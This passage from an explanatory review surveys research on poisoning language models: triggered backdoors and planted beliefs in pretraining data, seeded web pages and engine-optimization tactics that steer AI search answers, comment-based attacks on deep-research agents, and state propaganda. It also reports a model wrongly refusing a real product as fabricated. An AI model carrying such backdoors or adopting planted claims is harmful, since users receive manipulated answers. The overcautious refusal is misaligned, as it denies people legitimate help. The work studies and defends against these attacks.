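Most people use assistants that have been through post-training, so a planted preference affects these users only if it survives that stage. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of poisoned text in models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The models then went through clean instruction tuning and clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

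Three of the four kinds still had a measurable effect. The trigger for producing gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another trigger made models repeat their input, which could expose an operator's private instructions. Planted beliefs needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about the subject. These beliefs covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, including the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. Poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did. For example, the largest poisoned model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

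The exception was a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, although the trigger often made their writing incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, so a more capable model might respond differently.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that planted beliefs survived instruction tuning much less well. In the largest model tested, poisoning at a rate of 0.1% raised the preference for the promoted brand by 19.0 points before instruction tuning but only 2.6 points afterwards. About 14% of the effect remained, compared with about 40% in the smallest model.

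The speaker labels in the poisoned text made little difference before tuning but may have mattered afterwards. The figures in the table come from texts that labelled the speakers as user and assistant, as in a chat transcript. When the text had no labels, and so read more like an ordinary comment, the largest model's score still rose by 18.2 points before tuning. After tuning, its score was 0.3 points below the clean model's with no labels and 2.2 points above it with question and answer labels. With only 20 test items for each pair of brands, differences this small could be due to chance.

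The 2.6-point figure is more relevant for estimating the effect on a deployed assistant, and a test of the base model (the model before post-training) would overstate that effect about sevenfold. Even 2.6 points may overstate what users would notice, because the figure compares the probabilities of prepared answers, and a small shift in probability may never change what the model writes. The base model result still matters for openly released base models, since other companies can build products on them using their own post-training.

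Beliefs persisted better in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, but the reason is unclear because those models differed in several ways. They were up to five times as large, went through preference training as well as instruction tuning, and were post-trained on different data. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since the larger models in the brand experiment kept less of the effect.

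Studies also differ on how long backdoors persist. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they too planted them after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It examines whether a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive all of an agent's later training and lead it to take a harmful action.

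Poison that survives can be hard to detect. Without the trigger, the models that Zhang and colleagues had poisoned to write gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones by perplexity. NYU Langone, the hospital system of the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team ran the medical experiment, reported that standard benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. The team did better by checking answers against a database of known medical relationships, which flagged 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. This kind of check needs a trusted record of the facts, which exists for much of medicine but not for questions like which car brand is more comfortable.

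## How seeded pages enter answers through live search

A seeded page that an answer engine finds through search doesn't have to pass the filters on training data, and post-training can't wear away its effect. The page faces other obstacles. The engine has to search for words that the page matches, find the page, choose it over its competitors and then use what it contains. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, split a seeder's chance of success into two parts:

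P(mentioned) = P(returned) × P(mentioned | returned)

P(returned) is the chance that a search returns the seeded text to the model. P(mentioned | returned) is the chance that the answer then mentions whatever the seeder is promoting.

Published experiments measure different parts of this formula. Some researchers put real pages on the web, which tests the whole process, but to avoid misleading the public, they mostly write about things that don't exist. Others insert text into search results before the model receives them. This lets them safely study questions people really ask, but they have to assume that the seeder has already completed some of the steps needed to get the text into the results.

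### The steps of an answer engine

The engine first turns the user's question into search queries, and it can miss a page if those queries leave out the words needed to find it. Liu and colleagues published posts about ten invented subjects and asked ten answer engines about each for a week. None of the 210 answers about one subject, a scented storage box, cited the posts or repeated their claims, apparently because the engines misread or rewrote the product's name.

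A user's wording can also make a chatbot more likely to use a seeded page. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 pages of false but harmless claims and put questions about them to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to an otherwise neutral question, the share of answers that used or linked to the page rose from 31% to 39%. A seeder therefore gains if people pick up the page's phrases elsewhere, such as on a forum, and repeat them to a chatbot.

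The search service must also have the page in its index. Fifteen of the 56 pages were on new websites that the researchers had not submitted to Google, and none of them appeared in any answer. Pages on new websites that they had submitted appeared in 29% of answers, and pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56%. ChatGPT, however, used the submitted pages on new sites slightly more often than those on the older site. The sites also differed in hosting and in how many other pages linked to them, so age may not explain the difference.

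Answer engines read only some of the pages they find and cite fewer still. At this stage, the website can matter more than the text. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that answer engines often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site showed up first. The most successful of the rarely or never cited sites needed 20 articles before any engine picked one up, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

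A page can also go uncited for mechanical reasons. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists how an engine's software reads the page's code, how the page is structured and how much text fits into the model's prompt.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and it may cite a page without using anything distinctive from it. Liu and colleagues tracked this by planting made-up names and figures in their articles. After engines began citing the articles about an invented keyboard, 36% of their answers cited one, but only 5% repeated a planted detail. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, only 5 of 504 answers used a seeded page without linking to it.

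### Generative engine optimization

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They rewrote web pages by, for example, adding statistics or references to authoritative sources, then measured how visible the pages became in AI-generated answers. The methods raised visibility by up to 40%, and which ones worked depended on the subject. Some pages that started lower in the search results gained more. According to Guerra and colleagues, adding citations raised the visibility of fifth-place pages by up to 115%.

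Later researchers automated the rewriting. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes AutoGEO, a program that learns which features an engine prefers and rewrites pages to match.

The 40% figure applies only to pages the engine has already found. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) explains that most GEO research keeps the set of candidate pages fixed to isolate the effect of rewriting. These studies therefore leave out P(returned), the probability that the search returns the page at all, and a new or obscure page is most likely to fail at that step.

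Guerra and colleagues tested rewriting with the search step included. They examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a sample of difficult search questions. Pages with accurate technical terms or statistics had more than twice the odds of retrieval, while pages with fluent prose had lower odds. The researchers then added five promising features, including statistics, citations and an early summary, to 46 of their own 56 pages and left them out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. With so few pages, the test could rule out only a large effect, roughly a doubling of the odds. Rewriting may also matter less on an invented subject, where a page has no competition.

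### Sites that engines cite and anyone can post on

A seeder without an established website may find it easiest to get into the results by posting on someone else's. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten Chinese and Western answer engines and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Each engine's 20 most cited sites supplied between 21% of its citations (DeepSeek) and 71% (Baidu's Wenxin). Between six and ten of each engine's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish.

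The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both. Eighteen put posts online within minutes or without visible review. Reddit was harder because it requires earlier activity and its moderators often delete posts. The companies running the answer engines therefore rely on other companies' rules about who may post. These findings are not evidence that the cited pages were false or that anyone had manipulated them.

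A post that reaches one engine's users may never reach another's. When the researchers compared the top-20 lists of two engines, on average only about a fifth of all the sites listed appeared on both.

To test whether the engines would cite new posts, Liu and colleagues published articles about a fictitious engineering method, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, on nine platforms that the engines often cited. Eight of the ten engines cited the articles within seven days. Posting more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. In a separate test on one platform, an invented gadget with one article received 24 citations, and another with 20 articles received 128. Each gadget had a different number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the gadgets themselves.

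The $14 purchase from a GEO vendor had a similar result with far less effort. Doubao's answer also repeated invented terms that the researchers had planted. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often.

The researchers say they do not claim "reliable targeted manipulation of arbitrary answers, rankings, or recommendations", and their weaker results support that caution. The main experiment covered the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the invented keyboard and a question of opinion. Over the whole first week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

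The later test, with ten invented subjects, was more successful. For nine of them, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail, though that is a weak measure of success with 210 answers per subject. Across the 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% repeated a planted detail. The most successful subject, a photography project, reached eight of the ten engines, but DeepSeek did not cite a post about any of the ten subjects.

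### Invented subjects

Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter who wrote the hot-dog page, needed only a personal website with little traffic. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes also inventing a ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill. The interviewer searched for it during the recording, and Google's AI summary presented the imaginary officers as real. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the hot-dog topic. Germain's pages filled data voids, since the web held little or nothing else on either subject.

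Guerra and colleagues created their 56 data voids in five ways. They attached a false detail to a recent event, coined a new term, gave an old term a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea, or made up a conspiracy theory. For example, one page explained why all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Before publishing, the researchers asked ChatGPT about each subject to check that it could find little or nothing.

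They filled each void with a single page. Twenty-five days later, they asked all three systems about every page in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 answers. The seeded page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. False details about recent events were the most likely to succeed and conspiracy theories the least likely, perhaps because loaded questions make the models more cautious. They found no clear difference between the three systems or the three tones.

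Of the 149 answers that cited or used a seeded page, only 26.8% expressed any doubt about it, for instance by calling the claim unconfirmed. Answers expressed doubt 41% of the time when the question was skeptical and 16% when it was neutral, so a user who already has doubts is more likely to be warned.

Data voids can also mislead people who check facts for a living. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts thinking he had missed something major in his reporting for ProPublica. He had instead run into a loop between a real company's fictional website and Google's AI answers. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Some researchers also use data voids to explain why chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites.

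### Subjects with real competition

A seeded page has advantages on an invented subject that it lacks on a familiar one. Hardly any other page matches the query, so the search engine has little else to choose from, and nothing in the model's prompt contradicts the page's claim. The user's query also already contains the seeder's term. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a made-up children's supplement called Ulvexa. Their tests correspond to a parent asking whether Ulvexa is safe. If the parent instead asked which supplements are safe for children, Ulvexa's page would have to compete with medical sites, shops and established brands.

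Seeded articles can be cited much less often when a subject is already widely discussed. For the opinion question in their main experiment, Liu and colleagues published articles arguing over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. In the first week, only three engines cited the articles, in 16 answers, or roughly 5% of those on the question. Three answers repeated a planted detail. The Cactus Gravity Protocol, with about the same number of answers, produced 129 citations. The two subjects also differ in other ways, so the researchers do not attribute the whole gap to existing coverage.

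Guerra and colleagues tied one of their pages to a heavily reported story, the Jeffrey Epstein case, and the page's claim appeared in one of nine answers. Nine answers are too few to support a conclusion, and the researchers did not otherwise compare data voids with well-covered subjects.

Existing coverage protects an answer only if the engine finds it and the model interprets it correctly. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming the hot-dog title for herself, the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that other articles about his ranking reinforced it, including his own BBC article saying it was false. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about those claims.

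Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, studied competition more directly by simulating it. They collected real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, replaced either the top result or the top three with fakes that promoted a chosen brand, and had 13 models answer using the altered results. An attack succeeded only if the model recommended the brand, a stricter test than whether it cited the fake page. The overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the type of fake also made a large difference.

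| What the fake results contained | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence, hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for an otherwise neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an authoritative institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
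| An authoritative page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Models almost always ignored hidden instructions, which suggests that developers have had some success training them against prompt injection. They were much more likely to accept false evidence, especially when it seemed to come from several places. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, one fake page succeeded 39% of the time, two different pages 55% and three 77%. Neither repeating the same page nor placing it higher in the results raised the success rate.

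Some failed attacks still had an effect. When the fakes cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the brand still moved noticeably towards the attacker's aim. GPT-5.4-mini scored these shifts and judged the recommendations, although it was also one of the 13 models tested.

These rates assume that the search has returned the fakes, so they correspond to P(mentioned | returned). On a popular question, much of the difficulty is getting the fakes into the results. If a seeder had a one-in-ten chance of placing three pages there, the 72.7% for Gemini 3 Flash would fall to about 7%.

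Adding text to a page that already ranks well avoids much of this difficulty. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this method in deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. Three open-source agents answered 176 questions in 11 groups, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or which antivirus program to buy. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from Reddit, YouTube and other sites where users supply the content. In most groups, some of the same threads and videos kept coming up however the question was worded.

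The researchers then simulated a comment on one such page. For each agent and group of questions, they took the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented brand to its search summary. For one agent, STORM, the altered text came back in 76.2% of runs, and 48.6% of those runs produced a report that named the brand:

0.762 × 0.486 ≈ 0.37, or 37% of all runs

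The overall rates for the other two agents were 31% and 22%. In one case, 12 words added to a Reddit thread led an agent to describe a nonexistent restaurant near Austin as "highly recommended". When the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with a longer passage at the end, 18% to 31% of reports still named the brand.

The results varied a lot by subject. When agents retrieved the text, 45% to 100% of reports on alternatives to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance named the invented service, but at most 30% of reports on cryptocurrency investments named the invented coin. The attack could not work on weight-loss supplements because no agent retrieved the target page again. In a larger test of 460 questions adapted from online supplement communities, 10% of reports named a compound that does not exist.

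A real seeder might have less success than the researchers did. They picked their target pages after seeing what the agents had retrieved, and they assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that the search service would index it. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. But a real comment could attract votes and move up the page. Commercial agents differ in their exposure. On the same questions, 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research went to sites with user-written content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers did not attack either agent, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web.

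### Defences and the people they disadvantage

Operators can change how much weight an engine gives to different sources. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute to an answer, taking a page's origin into account when ranking it, and treating new posts on open platforms with caution, particularly when several similar ones appear at once. They did not test these measures. A limit on each site would worsen answers to narrow questions when most of the relevant information is on one specialist site. Ranking recent posts by unknown authors lower would disadvantage eyewitnesses, new businesses and independent researchers as well as seeders. It would also favour anyone who can afford an established website, including well-funded seeders.

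A simpler defense is a blocklist. Zhang and colleagues blocked one research agent from using eight sites with user-written content, which made their attack impossible on those sites. The agent did not search for replacements, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider the loss of user-written content serious, because neither this score nor their measure of source diversity captures first-hand experience well. Someone trying to cancel a subscription may learn more from other customers than from the company's website, and a blocklist removes those customers' advice along with the seeded comments.

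Filtering individual passages would exclude fewer honest contributors, but the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried worked poorly. One common method discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches the garbled passages that some attacks use. But the seeded text in this study was more fluent than ordinary users' writing, so such a filter would tend to remove the genuine comments and keep the fakes. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a poisoned report differed from its clean version by only a few sentences.

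An operator can also instruct the model to examine its sources and cross-check claims. Chen and colleagues found that such a prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. But a model can also be too cautious and reject real products. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main experiment, about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With no fake results present, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave a useful answer in none. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers added fake results, it recommended a nonexistent add-on every time. The rejections did not recur in small tests with other software, so they may be specific to OpenClaw. Even so, a model that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise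 would most hurt the makers of new and little-known products.

Protection from seeded pages also depends on which model people can afford. In all four model families where Chen and colleagues tested both a smaller, cheaper model and a larger one, the cheaper one was easier to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, recommended the attacker's brand in 12.5% of cases. The researchers argue that operators should offer basic source checks to all users, especially for questions about health, money and law.

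Guerra and colleagues favour telling users when an answer has thin support. An engine could show a notice that it found only one source, or that all its sources are recent posts on sites where anyone can publish. Unlike a blocklist, this keeps unusual information available. But an engine would also find only one source for a rare disease that one clinic has described, or for a local dispute that one resident has written about. An honest author whom nobody else has yet cited would therefore get the same warning as a hoaxer. The researchers acknowledge that telling disinformation apart from niche, minority or emerging views may ultimately require human judgment.

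## State propaganda and state-controlled media

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of LLM grooming, the mass publication of propaganda meant for language models more than for human readers. It consists of about 150 websites that look like independent news outlets. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day.

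Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day to one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models and coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic. NewsGuard supports this reading by quoting John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

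The remark shows that a propagandist in Moscow had the idea, but neither it nor the low traffic proves what the network's operators intend. They might be trying to influence search engines, or to use the number of articles to impress whoever pays them. Operators of Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

### Why two audits disagreed

For the March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", which a test of 15 stories cannot show.

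Seven weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. An earlier NewsGuard audit of 19 Russian narratives had a similar result, 31.75%. That audit tested each narrative with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed it was true, and a request from someone openly trying to produce disinformation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. The third type of prompt tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, which is weak evidence of what it tells an ordinary user. Alyukov and colleagues criticise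 the March audit for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not publishing its full set of prompts.

The two teams also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim. They say NewsGuard's figure included answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

Neither sample is large enough to give a reliable general rate. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. If every chatbot had supported a false claim on one more question, the 5% would have risen to about 13%. The choice of chatbots also matters, since Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers and nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. NewsGuard tested six products that the other team did not, including Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat.

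Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 responded to questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 to questions about specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. Only four of the 34 answers used the citation to support a false claim, but just one of the other 30 identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

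The researchers treat data voids as an alternative to grooming, arguing that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations in answers to all kinds of questions. But the experiments with invented subjects showed that a seeder can succeed by filling a void, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create voids deliberately. Their results are better evidence against the broader fear that the network has changed what chatbots say about subjects the mainstream press covers well. The results are also better evidence about search than about training, because the researchers used chatbots connected to search engines and traced the network's influence through citations.

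### Later audits

Later researchers have tested more models and more questions, but their results still range from 4% to 71%, mainly because they measure different things.

For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in late 2025. Each question ended with an instruction to cite sources. Of the responses, 57% cited at least one source that FDD calls state-aligned, meaning that it follows a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence.

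This figure depends heavily on how FDD classified Al Jazeera, which gets most of its money from Qatar's government and appeared 52% of the time. Without Al Jazeera, the rate would be lower but still substantial. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, appeared in answers to 37% of the Gaza questions, and China Daily in answers to 20% of those on Taiwan. Pravda and the Russian state agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. A citation doesn't mean that the chatbot adopted the outlet's view. FDD found that the cited articles were often more extreme than the chatbots' answers.

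FDD's main explanation is that state-aligned outlets are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. It cites the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. FDD also credits Al Jazeera with successful generative engine optimization, but the outlet has more than a million free articles, which could earn it many citations even without optimization.

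In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of how AI models respond to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. Its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was using soldiers' corpses in meat products, and asked models from five companies about them in English, German and French. In 52% of the 3,000 responses, the model rejected or debunked the claim. In 16.6% it endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9% it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

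Miller (2026), the report's lead author, argues in *AI Manipulation* that the foundation set up its pages for AI systems, noting that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent, since few misinformation sites of any kind refuse AI crawlers. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six but disputes that Russia rigged the sites for AI. OpenAI objected that the model tested had since been retired and was never part of the public ChatGPT. Mistral objected that the researchers had tested a raw model without the checks built into its finished product.

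The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI deliberately chose data voids, which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Its figures show how badly models can do on such topics, but not how often people ask about them.

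*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 responses from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, a subject many people ask about. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, as it might have if a campaign had been timed to influence the vote. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve sources.

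| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims spread by Pravda | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims spread by Pravda | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| FDD | Three international conflicts | Citing a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Demos | 50 claims from a sanctioned source | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
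| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0–34.6%, by language |

Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots give users access to outlets that the EU has banned. Most did, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Providing this access may undermine the purpose of the sanctions even when the chatbot doesn't present the outlets' claims as true.

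The most recent evidence supports the lower estimates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise their December study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which used a tool they built to audit chatbots on a large scale. Leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work had suggested, even when asked about narratives the Kremlin was promoting. They did so even less often when asked general questions about Ukraine. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

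Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they tested too few models and questions. A larger sample makes a rate more precise, but the rate still depends on which questions the researchers choose. Greene and Shapiro's finding is therefore compatible with GDI's. Chatbots can answer most questions about Ukraine well and still fail badly on the few that only Kremlin-aligned sites have written about.

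### Seeding under contract

Israel's government has paid for content aimed at chatbots, and its contractor had to file the agreement with the US Justice Department. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for foreign governments to register and disclose it. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered his firm Clock Tower X, which works for Israel through Havas, an international advertising group. According to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), the contract calls for websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results", apparently meaning that ChatGPT and similar chatbots should present subjects the way Israel prefers.

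The original contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025, as Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports. A December amendment raised the value to $9 million. A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in total.

These sums do not show how much Israel spends on influencing chatbots, because the June filing labels every payment "Digital Advertising" and the contract also covers social media, podcasts and broadcasting. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traced where much of the first $15 million went. Parscale's firm paid $6 million to a company that sends people AI-written text messages, and almost $5 million to another for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising.

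The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted at least 11 websites, each with its own specialty. For example, Econora covers trade, Justorium covers law, and FactSignal presents itself as a fact-checker. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) describes articles the network published after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, which said that Iranians had celebrated the strikes and linked anti-war protesters to Chinese Communist Party funding. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows that the firm filed 38 batches of published material between 29 May and 2 August.

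Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to influence search results and chatbots. He defended this as correcting false claims by Iran, and called it "ethical and critical" to make sure AI systems have accurate information. If the only aim is to correct errors, this is content seeding but not data poisoning. However, the contract pays for "framing", which suggests an interest in more than factual accuracy.

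The campaign is more open than the Pravda network. In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson found a notice at the bottom of each site he examined saying that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel. One FactSignal article that Clock Tower X filed in March 2026 carries this notice among its footnotes. But a chatbot user may never see the notice. The Intercept points out that they would have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page.

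There is little public evidence that the sites have worked. The Washington Examiner tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite them and failed. Its test could not rule out an effect through training, because such an effect would not produce citations.

A second contractor for Israel, the New York media company Piro, seems to have had more success. The Jerusalem Post examined filings by Piro, which had $1 million in work orders from the same chain of clients. Piro distributes reports from the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The reports' titles are often questions a person might type into a chatbot, such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" The institute released more than 30 reports on each of two consecutive days in August 2026. Politico found that ChatGPT cited the institute in answers to neutral questions, and The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied on it heavily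 when asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral. Claude and Gemini did not cite it. These were spot checks, and the filings do not show how much of the money went to the institute.

Hanover discloses its government funding and does not call itself independent or neutral. It says it cites its sources and presents competing findings where evidence is contested. Each of its reports could therefore be accurate, and they could still bias an AI model's answer if they are among the few pages that address a question in the user's exact words.

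Israel's contracts are unusual, at least among those on public record. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of another foreign or domestic lobbying interest manipulating search results in this way. But US filings cover only agents who register. A government could seed content through its own staff, contractors abroad or people who ignore the law, and none of that would appear in the filings.

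### Media control in the training data

A government can also influence AI models by controlling the press at home, even if nobody involved is thinking about AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies of this, five of them about China.

They first searched for Chinese state-coordinated media, which they define as news that the state scripts or selects, in CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. To find copied passages, they compared how often each five-word sequence appeared in two documents. If a sequence *i* appears *aᵢ* times in one document and *bᵢ* times in the other, the similarity is:

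Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match, because web pages include advertisements and other text around an article.

About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for politics, reaching almost 24% for some of the political leaders and institutions the researchers searched for. Documents about football and the weather matched at around the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web before a crawler copied it.

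The second study looked for signs that commercial models had learned the same text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models continued with a close copy of the rest. The models reproduced 3% to 10% of the phrases this way, at least as often as they reproduced common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the phrases, but it doesn't show that the phrases affected the views the models express.

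The third study tested that effect directly. The researchers continued pretraining Meta's open model Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or other Chinese web pages. They then trained every version on the same English instructions and asked it political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

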